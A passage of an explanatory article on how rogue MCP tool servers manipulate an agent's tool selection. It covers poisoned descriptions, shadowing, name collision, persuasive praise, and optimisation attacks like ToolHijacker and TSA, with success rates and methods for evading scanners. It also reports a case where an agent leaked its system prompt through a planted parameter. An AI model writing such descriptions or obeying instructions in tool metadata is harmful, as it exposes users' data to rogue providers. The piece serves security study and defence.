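# How rogue tool servers manipulate an AI agent's choice of tools, and why this is hard to detect

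## How an agent finds, chooses and calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model that plans, calls tools, reads the results and plans again in a loop. A tool is anything a program can do on request, such as looking up the weather, querying a database or sending an email. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, the application that runs the agent, known as the host, connects to tool servers, which are programs that offer tools. Anyone can write one. The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which are written by each tool's provider. A malicious provider can therefore write a description that makes the model choose its tool over an equally good one, or that changes how the agent uses another provider's tool. The rogue tool can then return the right answer and keep a copy of the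 data it received, while the call looks ordinary to the user and to network monitoring software.

Many providers offer tools. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries, the catalogues where users look for servers to install.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for the weather in San Francisco. The Model Context Protocol's architecture overview (2026) uses this kind of tool call as its example.

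Beforehand, the user adds one or more servers to the host's configuration. The entry for a local server holds a command that starts a program on the user's machine, and the entry for a remote server holds a web address. The host creates a separate connector, called a client, for each server. The host may query a server for the protocol versions and features it supports, but since the protocol's July 2026 revision it can skip this step and send its first real request without it.

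That request is usually for the list of tools. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a display title, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that lists the parameters and their types. The name, description and schema make up the tool's metadata. In the example, the tool is named weather_current and has a required parameter for the location and an optional one for the units.

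The host merges the entries from all its servers into one registry and makes it available to the model. Li and Gao logged the traffic between hosts and models and found three kinds of content in each request to the model: a system prompt, which the host's developers wrote in advance; the tool list, which includes both the host's built-in tools and the servers' tools; and the context, which is the user's current and earlier requests.

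The model compares the user's request with the descriptions and returns the name of a tool and its arguments, which are the values for the tool's parameters (here "San Francisco" and "imperial"). Microsoft tells developers who connect to its documentation server that agents use the descriptions both to pick the tool and to decide on the parameters. The model has no connections of its own, so the host takes the call, may ask the user to approve it, and sends the name and arguments to the server. The server runs whatever code it has behind that name and sends back a result, usually text. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either calls another tool or answers the user. A server can also reply that it needs more input, such as a user name, and the host then obtains it and repeats the call with the answer attached.

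Under the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), servers should receive only the necessary context and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A remote server therefore receives a user's data mainly through the arguments of tool calls. The model writes those arguments, so this isolation depends on how well the model judges what information a tool needs.

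### Loading every tool or searching for a few

A host with a few servers can load every tool definition into the model's context. With many servers, this uses a lot of tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text). Guidance for client developers from the Model Context Protocol compares loading all definitions at the start, which takes about 150,000 tokens, with loading only those the task requires, which takes about 2,000. The second approach is called progressive discovery. The host still fetches every server's tool list, but it keeps the definitions out of the model's context and gives the model a search tool instead. The model writes a query, the search returns a shortlist, and the host loads the full definitions of those tools for the model to choose from.

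By late 2026 the main coding agents offered this, each under its own conditions:

- **Claude Code.** Cyrus' *What is MCP Tool Search?* quotes the announcement of January 2026 by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who gave as the reason that a single server may have more than 50 tools. In its automatic setting, as Anthropic documents it, the search switches on once the tool definitions exceed 10 per cent of the model's context window. Below that, every tool loads as before.
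- **Codex CLI.** OpenAI's agent made tool search the default on 25 June 2026 for servers that advertise the capability, according to Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Search by Default*, an independent blog post. It ranks tools with BM25, a long-established formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.
- **Copilot CLI.** GitHub has the search on by default when enough tools are connected, but only for GPT-5.4 and later and for a list of Claude models that excludes Haiku. With any other model, Copilot CLI loads all tools at the start.

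In other agents, such as Nous Research's Hermes, the user has to turn the search on. Whether a model sees every tool description or only some of them therefore depends on the host, the model, the settings and the number of tools connected.

When a host shortlists tools, a search function makes part of the choice, but it may rely on the same provider-written text as the model. The gateway policy in MuleSoft's *MCP Tools Progressive Disclosure Policy*, for example, matches the query against tool names and descriptions. A rogue provider must then get its tool shortlisted by the search and chosen by the model, which papers on these attacks treat as separate objectives of retrieval and selection. The search also gives some protection, because a description that isn't shortlisted does not enter the model's context and so cannot influence how the model uses other tools. A host that loads everything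 puts the text of every connected server in the model's context at each request, including servers whose tools have nothing to do with the task.

### Nothing ties the description to the code

The host receives a tool's description in one message and its result in another. If the server is remote, the code that produces the result runs on the provider's machine, where the host can't observe it. The protocol's checks cover the format of the data. A host can check the arguments against the schema, and if the provider has declared a format for results, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, recommends that clients validate the results against it. A weather tool that returns a correctly formatted temperature passes these checks whether or not it also stores the location.

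The protocol's maintainers have discussed this problem in connection with annotations, optional labels that let a provider declare, for example, that a tool only reads and changes nothing. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked when the labels were first proposed how a client would use a flag that it knows it cannot trust, the maintainers recall in a blog post of March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the resulting compromise, every annotation counts as a hint, clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. The maintainers give the example of a server that labels a tool read-only but deletes the user's files anyway. They also observe that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. With these clients, a user who installs a server in effect vouches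 for all the text it supplies.

The key principles in the overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification include treating descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a rule that hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. The consent rule is weaker than it looks, because its "must" is in lower case and the specification gives such words their formal meaning only in capitals. In the chapter on tools, which does use capitals, treating annotations as untrusted is a MUST, but keeping a human in the loop who can refuse a call is a SHOULD, which means it is only recommended.

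Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for C# developers, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. A host can ignore an annotation and still offer the tool. It is hard to see what distrusting a description would mean in practice, because the model relies on descriptions to make these decisions. Without them, it would have little more than names and parameter lists to go by.

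The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, does not change this. It is the fifth version, counting the launch release, and was still the latest when *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reviewed the series in mid-November 2026. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the end of sessions and of the opening handshake, cache times and a stable order for tool lists, and stricter authorization rules, but no way to check a description against what the tool does. Better authorization helps against stolen or misdirected access tokens, but a server with valid credentials can still misdescribe its tools. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026, one of them by GitHub and OpenAI, and none appears among the July changes. Products also lag behind the specification. Anthropic was still rolling out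 support on the day of the release, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and MuleSoft's policy covers only the June 2025 revision and earlier ones.

### The model reads descriptions and requests together

The host may keep the user's request and the tool list in separate fields, but the model processes them as one body of text. The maintainers acknowledge in their post on annotations that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar entry. A tool description is arguably a better place for an attacker's instructions than any of these. It is supposed to explain when and how to use the tool, so the model has good reason to follow it, and it can be in the context before the agent opens any web page.

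Descriptions from different providers also appear together there. Users routinely combine several servers in one session, so the maintainers regard risk as a property of the session. For example, whether a tool that searches emails is safe depends on what else the agent can call.

A host may carry out a tool call even when the call makes no sense. Li and Gao tested this on four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) with up to three models each (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and ran every experiment five times for each pairing of host and model. In one experiment, the model asked for a tool that no longer existed and appeared only in the conversation history, and the host invoked it anyway. Li and Gao present these runs as proof that the problem can occur and make no claim about how often it does. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask for the wrong tool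 less often, but a better model does not add the missing check to the host.

The last step is the user's approval. The hosts in the survey ask the user to confirm each call by default, but they also offer a mode that runs tools automatically. Some displays collapse the arguments, so the user has to expand them to see what data is being sent. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxing, which limits what the agent's programs can access.

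### What the attacker controls

In Li and Gao's threat model, the attacker controls only the metadata of its own server. Li and Gao deliberately exclude malicious code because metadata is plain text that the usual analysis of program code does not cover. In practice, whoever runs a server also controls its code and replies and can change them at any time. The attacker does not control the language model, the host, the user's request or the other servers. It also cannot make a tool call itself, so it depends on the model to act on the text it supplies.

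An attacker who controls a tool's metadata also controls its schema, and so decides which values the model has to fill in. In *MCP Tools*, an article published by the software company Elastic, Beretta, Carlock and Pease tried this by adding a "context" parameter to a code-formatting tool, with a description that justified the parameter. GitHub Copilot filled the parameter with details of the user's workspace, a list of the available tools and part of its own system prompt.

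The risk also depends on where the server runs. A rogue remote server has to wait for the host to send it data, but a local server is a program on the user's machine, and its code can read files there without involving the model unless something restricts it.

In either case the user must first have connected the server. Li and Gao describe several ways this can happen. An attacker can publish a server under a name close to that of a well-known one, take over an honest server with access tokens that its owner left in a public configuration example, or claim an abandoned address that a registry still links to. Li and Gao's scanner checked servers from four of the registries and flagged 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions and 833 with exploitable flaws in the code. The scanner may have missed some suspicious descriptions, so the number of rogue descriptions in circulation could be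 higher than 18.

### Names for the attacks

A *selection attack* uses metadata written to make the agent pick the attacker's tool over an equally suitable one. *Tool poisoning* places harmful instructions in a tool's metadata, where the model reads them. *Tool shadowing* uses one tool's description to change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool, and it can work even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool. A *rug pull* makes a tool harmful after the user has approved it.

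The categories overlap, since a description that shadows another tool is usually also poisoned. But a selection attack may contain only flattering claims about the tool, with no instructions.

Papers also use these names differently. Selection attacks are also called tool spoofing, tool hijacking and preference manipulation. Beretta and colleagues discuss some of them under "tool name collision", in which two servers offer tools with the same or similar names. This can happen because the protocol specifies unique names only within a single server and leaves the host to distinguish between tools from different servers. They use "implicit tool call" for tool shadowing in the sense given above. Li and Gao use "tool shadowing" only for attacks in which a description steers the model towards certain arguments, which then exploit a flaw in a tool's code, for instance by smuggling commands into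 a database query. Success rates for "tool shadowing" in different papers may therefore refer to different attacks.

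## How wording and list order affect which tool is chosen

In experiments, models seldom split requests evenly between two tools that do the same job equally well. They favour one because of how its provider worded the description or laid out the parameters, or because of its place in the list. Effective wording can be ordinary sales language with no hidden instruction, and selection attacks exploit the same preferences.

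### Uneven shares among equivalent tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues measured how unevenly models choose among real tools (*BiasBusters*, 2025). They took the tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, and formed ten groups, each with five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five tools could satisfy, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They ran every request five times on each model, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

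Blankenstein and colleagues measured bias as the total variation distance from an equal split, δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|, where K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of calls that tool i receives. With five tools, bias is 0 if each receives 20 per cent of calls and 0.8 if one receives every call. They calculated it once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then averaged the two. Across seven models, the average ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

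A tool's position in the list mattered most where no tool was a clear favourite. DeepSeek had the weakest preference for particular tools (0.25) and the strongest for particular positions (0.50). Most of the models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to favour the same tools. A description that gets a tool chosen by one of them may therefore work on others, which matters to an attacker who doesn't know which model a host uses.

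The researchers could only partly explain the preferences. The best predictor was how closely a description matched the request in meaning, but a regression explained less than 40 per cent of the variation even with all seven features they recorded, including length, readability and the number of promotional words. When they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in a group, the two tools' shares reversed in one group and hardly changed in another. Some of the preference may come from training. After the small model Qwen3-8B was trained further on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with one tool's metadata, that tool's share rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent.

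### Editing one copy of a tool

Real tools differ in many ways at once, so their popularity can't show the effect of wording alone. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a tool with a copy that had an edited description. They took the tools and tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. When the two copies were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first one listed in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent, a result found in the preprint, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*.

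Editing the description could have an even larger effect. Adding one assertive sentence could get a tool used more than seven times as often as its unedited copy, and combining several edits could get it used more than eleven times as often. The published version extends the comparison from 10 models to 17 and reports a more than tenfold gain for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. The edits included usage examples and claims that the tool is actively maintained. But the assertive sentence also urges the model to call the tool whenever it can, which is close to an instruction, so these results do not separate the effect of praise from the effect of commands.

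### What praise alone does

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested praise that contains neither a command nor a checkable fact, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". A script confirmed that the phrases contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. In each trial, the model received one request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one tool. The listings had the same functional description, and every trial ran with them in both orders. In the main comparison, neutral filler evened out their length.

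The main evidence comes from two preregistered studies, meaning that Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. One study varied the praise and the other varied the format of the listing. Both tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on 14 applications. Wang held back three of the applications until the analysis was final. The table shows results for the other 11, as the percentage-point change in the share of trials in which the model chose the edited tool.

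| Text added to one of two equivalent tools | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Claim that the tool is popular | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by unnamed experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of good outcomes | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

The smallest effects are uncertain. Neither the endorsement nor the promise of good outcomes had a significant effect for nano after correction for multiple tests, and mini's interval for the promise includes zero. The last row is more troubling, because a factual specification, such as the resolution of the forecast grid, did no better than calling the tool world-class. All four kinds of praise together beat the specification by 16 points for nano and roughly matched it for mini.

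Suppose that a host handles 1,000 weather requests with two equivalent tools, that the model must call one of them each time, and that each tool comes first in half the requests. Without praise, an even split gives each tool 500 requests. If one provider adds all four kinds of praise, its tool's share rises by 43 points, so it receives about 930 requests and the other tool about 70. A rogue provider that did this would receive the locations from about 430 more requests, although its forecasts would be no better than before.

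The even split is an assumption, but it is close to the baselines Wang measured. Praise raised the tool's share from 53 to 96 per cent with nano and from 47 to 90 per cent with mini, a gain of 43 points each. Those final shares equal 960 and 900 of the 1,000 requests in the example. On the held-out applications, the gain was smaller, at 35 points with nano and 31 with mini, which would give about 850 and 810 requests from an even start. The gain also depends on the tool's starting share, since a tool that already receives 70 per cent of requests can gain at most 30 points.

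These results seem to conflict with *BiasBusters*, where promotional words hardly predicted a tool's popularity. But *BiasBusters* counted promotional words in 50 existing descriptions that also differed in many other ways, while Wang added praise to one of two otherwise equivalent descriptions. Praise may have a large effect only when the descriptions give the model no other reason to choose. An attacker who copies a popular tool's functions creates this situation.

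### When the praised tool is worse

In another set of trials, Wang gave the praised tool a limitation that made it unsuitable for the request. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. But when the tool's numeric limit was too small, praise raised the share of trials in which nano chose it from 16 to 51 per cent, and the share for mini from 0 to 21 per cent.

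How often nano made this mistake depended on the task. In file management, the user had a 300 MB file and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano chose the inadequate tool in 50 per cent of trials without praise and 80 per cent with it. In web search, where the user needed 15 sources and the praised tool returned five, the rate rose from 8 to 68 per cent. In email, where the message had 120 recipients and the praised tool allowed three, the rate rose only from 0 to 20 per cent. Comparing different units, or numbers that are close together, may be harder for the model, but six applications are too few to establish this.

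Wang separated numeric limits from the others only after seeing the data. In the preregistered test, which pooled both kinds, the increases were 13 points for nano and 14 for mini, and only mini's met the criterion set in advance.

Praise did little for a tool that openly requested more data than it needed. In that test, the worse weather tool requested the user's precise location and contacts and shared location data with partners. All four kinds of praise raised nano's choice of such tools by only 3 points, and mini never chose one. This offers limited reassurance, because the test requests included an explicit statement that no personal data was needed, which real users seldom add, and a rogue provider has no reason to disclose what it does with the data.

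### The place in the list

When Wang's two listings were identical, a tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher when it was listed first than when it was listed second, for both models. In the earlier example, the first tool would get about 860 requests and the second about 140.

The preferred position varies between models. In an exploratory study by Wang, which was not preregistered, DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models chose the first of two neutral listings in 80 to 97 per cent of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second in 79 per cent. An attacker therefore can't rely on one position for every model, and usually doesn't control the host's merged list. A stable order, which the protocol's July 2026 revision introduced for tool lists, doesn't remove the bias and may even give the same tool the advantage at every request.

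Wording can make up for a bad position. Nano chose a praised tool in second place in 98 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent for an unpraised tool in first place. Mini chose the two about equally often, at 82 and 86 per cent. Order also matters less when the listings give the model a clear reason to choose one tool. When only one of the tools covered the right region, nano chose it regardless of position.

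### The layout of the parameters

A provider controls a tool's other metadata as well as its description. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the metadata of 367,174 tools and found that tools with the same name often take different parameters. For instance, the 169 tools named send_email used 78 different sets of parameters.

The researchers tested whether such differences affect the choice by offering models two, three or five tools that differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. They used five tasks with 50 requests each and five models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They balanced the order of the tools and estimated its effect separately with a conditional logit model. In this model, the chance that the agent picks a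 tool is proportional to e^(β+γ), where β is the effect of the changed metadata and γ is the effect of the tool's position. A β of 0 means the change has no effect, and a β of 1 multiplies the odds that the agent picks the tool over an otherwise equal one by about 2.7.

Changes to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effects. With three tools, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters, which changes the odds by a factor of about 46, and 1.48 for server names, a factor of about 4. Models tended to prefer separate fields to one field that holds several values. In the email task, renaming the "to" field "recipient_id" cut the tool's share in a two-tool comparison to between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the model. Renaming it "receiver" left the share between 35 and 51 per cent. "recipient_id" probably did worse because it suggests an internal identifier, while the request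 contains an email address.

Much of this behaviour is sensible, since a careful programmer would also read a tool's parameters to judge whether it suits the request. When the user asked to copy someone on a message and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. But this also gives an attacker another way to get a tool chosen without using praise or instructions.

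Blankenstein and colleagues found parameters to be the least influential part of the metadata, but they scrambled only the text explaining each parameter, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure. The two experiments also used different models.

### How far the results carry

Wang calls the preregistered results provisional. Two raters were to judge, without knowing the results, whether any of the praise phrases made a checkable claim. Their ratings were not yet available, and dropping phrases on that basis could change the estimates. For budget reasons, mini completed the praise study on only 3 of the 11 applications used to develop the analysis. On the applications held back, the combined praise still worked, but no single kind of praise had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. These smaller samples could detect only large effects.

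Wang's exploratory study tested other models, giving DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini, the two GPT-5.4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a choice between a tool with a sales-heavy description and one with a neutral description. All five favoured the sales-heavy description, from about 68 per cent of trials for Claude to about 95 per cent for DeepSeek. When one tool in five had a sales-heavy description, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose it every time, and Claude chose it in 47 per cent of trials, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. The size of these effects is less reliable than their direction, because the sales-heavy descriptions were longer, contained some words about capabilities, and came from applications in which earlier runs had shown large effects. Claude did not respond to any single kind of praise when Wang tested each separately.

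None of these studies measures the effect of praise on a model released in the second half of 2026. The most recent, by Li and colleagues, ran in August and September of that year, but its fuller descriptions added explanations of parameters or results rather than praise. These explanations also tended to raise a tool's share. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where the model allowed it, and Wang planned a test of reasoning traces but did not run it. An agent that reasons at length before each call might choose more carefully, but the results for o4-mini, a reasoning model, give little reason to assume so.

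### Reducing the effect of wording and order

Warning the model worked poorly in Wang's exploratory study. A notice in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners reduced the choice of the sales-heavy tool in only one of five models, Claude, by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label on the tool itself lowered its share by 26 to 34 points in every model except DeepSeek. Such a label might help with advertising, but a rogue provider will not label its own tool, and a registry would have to know which tools to label.

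Wang's second preregistered study listed each tool's function and limits in separate fields and removed the sales text. When the praised tool's numeric limit was too small, this change raised the rate at which nano chose the capable tool from 49 to 88 per cent. The rate was 75 per cent with fields that kept the sales text and 84 per cent with ordinary prose without praise, so nano could compare the numbers quite well when there was no praise. Mini's rate rose from 89 to 100 per cent, and only removing the sales text improved it. Separate fields also reduced the influence of list order on both models.

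On this evidence, Wang recommends that registries list tools' capabilities and limits in fields, hide sales text from agents while they choose, and randomise the order of tools. Nobody has tested the three measures together as a full registry. The fields would also need checking, since a rogue provider could enter a false limit as easily as a flattering sentence. Wang did not test how a registry could check them.

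Wang describes providers' praise of their own tools as a prisoner's dilemma. If every provider praises its tool, the shares even out and no one gains from the effort, but a provider that stops alone loses traffic. If praise multiplies the odds of being chosen by 10, as it roughly did for mini, and only one of two otherwise equal tools is praised, the other would receive 1 request in 11. Honest listings are therefore likely to contain sales language too, and a scanner that treated such language as a sign of attack would flag many harmless tools.

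Blankenstein and colleagues propose that a small model, Qwen3-14B in their tests, first pick out all the tools that can handle the request, and that the program then select one of them at random. In a test of 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, 99.6 per cent of the tools the small model kept were suitable, and it found 88.6 per cent of all the suitable ones. The method reduced the combined bias of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.38 to 0.09.

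Choosing at random among suitable tools removes the advantage of praise in a tool's description, but it also ignores real differences in quality. A rogue tool that does its job still counts as suitable and gets an equal share of requests, or about 200 of 1,000 if five tools qualify. Its provider could raise that share by listing several copies under different names.

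## How an attacker writes a description that wins the choice

A provider who adds praise to a description is guessing which wording will make the model pick the tool. An attacker can instead write many versions, test each one on a model and keep those that the model picks. In most published tests, descriptions made this way won well over half of the requests, even on models the attacker had not used for testing.

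### The shortlist and the final pick

In a host that searches for tools, a rogue tool has to reach the shortlist before the model can pick it. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolHijacker around these two steps. They define the search step as follows:

Top-k(q; D) = the k tools dᵢ in D with the highest Sim(f_q(q), f_d(dᵢ))

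Here q is the user's request, D is the library of available tools, dᵢ is the description of one tool, and k is the length of the shortlist. The functions f_q and f_d turn the request and the description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and Sim measures how close these lists are. With k = 5, the search shortlists the five tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request.

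The share of requests that a tool wins is then the product of two probabilities:

P(win) = P(on the shortlist) × P(picked, if on the shortlist)

Suppose a host handles 1,000 weather requests. A rogue weather tool makes the shortlist for 90 per cent of them, and the model picks it from 80 per cent of the shortlists that include it. The tool receives 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 720 requests. The attacker then replaces some of the text about forecasts with a stronger sales pitch. The model now picks the tool from 95 per cent of the shortlists that include it, but the new description is less similar in meaning to a weather request, so the tool makes the shortlist only 60 per cent of the time. It receives 570 requests, 150 fewer than before. If a host loads every tool instead of making a shortlist, the number of requests the tool receives depends only on how often the model picks it.

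ToolHijacker writes the description in two halves. The first describes the tool's function in terms close to likely user requests, and the second pushes the model to pick the tool. Shi and colleagues tested the halves separately on one task with GPT-4o. With the full description, the tool was on every shortlist and the model chose it for 99 per cent of requests. With only the first half, the tool was still on every shortlist, but the model chose it for just 5 per cent of requests, less than the 20 per cent that an even split among five tools would give. With only the second half, the tool was on 65 per cent of shortlists and the model chose it for 63 per cent of requests, so the model picked the tool nearly every time it was shortlisted.

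The search step helps stop crude attacks. In a library of 199 tools, five older attacks that rely on hand-written commands to the model got GPT-4o to choose the malicious tool for between 0.4 and 32 per cent of requests. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the search, because a bare command has little in common with the user's request. ToolHijacker succeeded on 96.43 per cent of requests in the same library. In a library of 9,650 tools, its malicious tool was shortlisted for 95.14 per cent of requests and chosen for 85.14 per cent, so GPT-4o picked it from about 89 per cent of the shortlists that included it.

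All four search models in these tests compare meanings, while Codex CLI's BM25 ranking compares words. The results may not carry over to BM25 exactly, but a description that uses the same words as likely requests should rank well there too.

### Imitation, praise and false claims

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines two selection attacks that involve no trial and error. In name collision, the attacker gives its tool almost the same name as the target tool, for instance by adding a version number. In preference manipulation, the attacker copies the target's description and puts a promotional sentence in front of it.

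The benchmark runs both attacks on ten models with working tools. It counts a trial as a success only if the agent calls the attacker's tool and then does something harmful, such as changing a file or handing over information that the tool doesn't need. On this measure, name collision succeeded in 14.62 per cent of trials on average, and preference manipulation in 30 to 42.5 per cent, depending on the harmful step.

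These rates understate how often models chose the attacker's tool, most clearly for GPT-5. When the tool had an extra parameter for the model's name, the attack succeeded in 86.25 per cent of trials, so GPT-5 must have called the tool at least that often. When the tool returned a fake error message containing instructions, the attack succeeded in only 1.25 per cent of trials. GPT-5 probably still called the tool in the failed trials but ignored the instructions.

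An attacker can also disparage competing tools. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool whose description falsely claims that the original is deprecated, meaning that its maintainers have retired it and advise against using it. In ten runs on each of four tools, this attack succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 90 per cent for a description that only claimed to be the best option. The totals were 35 and 29 successes out of 40, a difference that could be due to chance. The success criterion was also loose, because a run counted if the agent used the attacker's tool or if its output matched what the attacker intended. Still, a model cannot check a claim of deprecation against the code.

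GAPMA, an attack that Zihan Wang and colleagues proposed in *MPMA* (2026), uses advertising techniques. According to *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), a language model rewrites the tool's description in several styles, such as authoritative or exaggerated, then merges the results and tones down the excess. The attack never tests whether the new description gets the tool chosen. When Dai and colleagues put a tool with a GAPMA description up against nine others, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, chose it for 43 to 45 per cent of requests.

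### Practising on a stand-in

ToolHijacker assumes that the attacker cannot test wording on the victim's agent. The attacker cannot see the victim's tools, requests or shortlist, does not know which search function or model the host uses, and cannot query either one. The attacker knows only what kind of task to capture, such as weather forecasts, and builds a stand-in for everything else.

The objective is to find the tool text dₜ that maximises

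(1/m′) Σᵢ I[E′(qᵢ, Top-k′(qᵢ; D′ ∪ {dₜ})) = oₜ]

The primes mark the attacker's stand-ins for parts of the real system. The attacker invents m′ requests, q₁ to qₘ′, and assembles a practice library D′, then adds its own tool dₜ. Top-k′ is the shortlist from the practice search, and E′ is the practice model, which returns the name of the tool it picks. The indicator I equals 1 if that name is oₜ, the attacker's tool, and 0 otherwise. The sum divided by m′ is the share of invented requests for which the practice model picks the attacker's tool.

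Shi and colleagues used shortlists of five and only five invented requests, so each practice win adds 0.2 to the score. In a test on one task, the version of ToolHijacker that has a language model rewrite whole phrases needed only one invented request to produce a description that won 92 per cent of the real test requests. Another version, which uses the practice model's internal calculations to change individual tokens, won only 32 per cent after practising on one request but 98 per cent after seven.

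An attacker needs so little practice because the resulting description also works on new requests and new models. Requests for the same task have similar meanings even when their wording differs, so a description that works for five of them works for most others. Models also tend to favour the same tools, as Blankenstein and colleagues found with real tools. Shi and colleagues used each of eight models in turn as the stand-in and tried the resulting descriptions on all eight. The average success rate was between 94.75 and 99.5 per cent, although this again covers a single task. The lowest rate for any pairing was 70 per cent, with the old Llama-2-7B as the stand-in and Claude 3 Haiku as the victim.

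ToolHijacker transferred less reliably when Dai and colleagues ran it on more tools. Its descriptions won 75.17 per cent of requests on the practice model, Llama-3.3-70B, but only 42.55 per cent on a Qwen model built for coding. Dai and colleagues' own attack, TSA, transferred better. It won 88.65 per cent of requests on the same practice model, an average of 81.91 per cent across four other models, and 92.13 per cent on GPT-5. One possible reason for the higher rate on GPT-5 is that it is better at finding a suitable tool. Without any attack, GPT-5 chose correctly in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for Llama. A model that seldom chooses irrelevant tools leaves more requests for the rogue tool to win.

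An attacker does better with some idea of what the agent is for. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack, AMA, that rewrites a tool's name and parameters as well as its description. They simulated agents in ten fields, including IT operations and portfolio management, on four models. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its usual tools, success rates ranged from 81 per cent with GPT-4o-mini to just over 95 per cent with Gemma-3 27B. Without that knowledge, they ranged from 23 to 83 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini again had the lowest rate. Connecting the tools through MCP lowered most of the rates. The ranges were then 81 to 88 per cent with the knowledge and 20 to 75 per cent without it. However, the knowledge is easy to get. A provider who copies a popular weather tool already knows what its users will ask and which tools it competes with.

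### The feedback loop

ToolHijacker, AMA and TSA all use the same cycle. A language model writes several candidate descriptions. The attacker places each candidate among ordinary tools, sends the practice requests to the stand-in agent and records which tool it picks. The writing model then receives these results and produces new candidates. The cycle repeats until the agent consistently picks the attacker's tool or the attacker reaches a set limit on rounds.

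The three attacks differ in how they use failed attempts. AMA scores a candidate description by the share of requests it wins, with extra credit for improving on the version it came from, so a weak candidate can survive if it is improving quickly. AMA treats all losses alike, whereas TSA distinguishes between losses where the agent picks the legitimate target, an unrelated tool, or no tool. If the agent picks no tool, the description has probably drifted from the task, so TSA revises the text to be closer to earlier versions that won. TSA also shows the writing model both winning and losing examples, and it makes large changes while attempts are failing and small ones after a success.

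TSA has a second goal, which is to look ordinary. Dai and colleagues state the problem as maximising the chance of selection subject to

Δ(dₜ, d_b) ≤ η

where d_b is the description of the real tool that the attacker is imitating, Δ is the difference in meaning between the two texts, and η is a small limit. In practice TSA does not enforce this limit. It gives the writing model a perplexity score for each candidate, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a small language model, and asks for lower scores, because fluent text tends to be predictable. ToolHijacker has no such pressure in the version that rewrites phrases, and its descriptions contain open commands to choose the tool. TSA's read more like mild advertising, which also helps them past scanners.

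The process takes little computing time. TSA took an average of 273 seconds per tool on data-centre graphics processors, and the attacker needs to run it only once, before publishing the tool.

It is less clear how much the loop itself contributes. In Mo and colleagues' tests, prompting a language model to write attractive metadata, without AMA's rounds of testing, succeeded in 72 to 90 per cent of cases when the attacker knew the field. AMA added between 4 and 12 percentage points. The gain was far larger for TSA. A version that kept rephrasing the text but ignored the results won 40 per cent of requests, compared with 88.65 per cent for the full method. That version also used only one request and one fixed set of tools while revising the text, so not all of the difference is due to feedback. TSA may also have more to gain because it starts from a near copy of its rival's description, which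 contains little that would make the model choose it over the rival.

### Rival tools and extra copies

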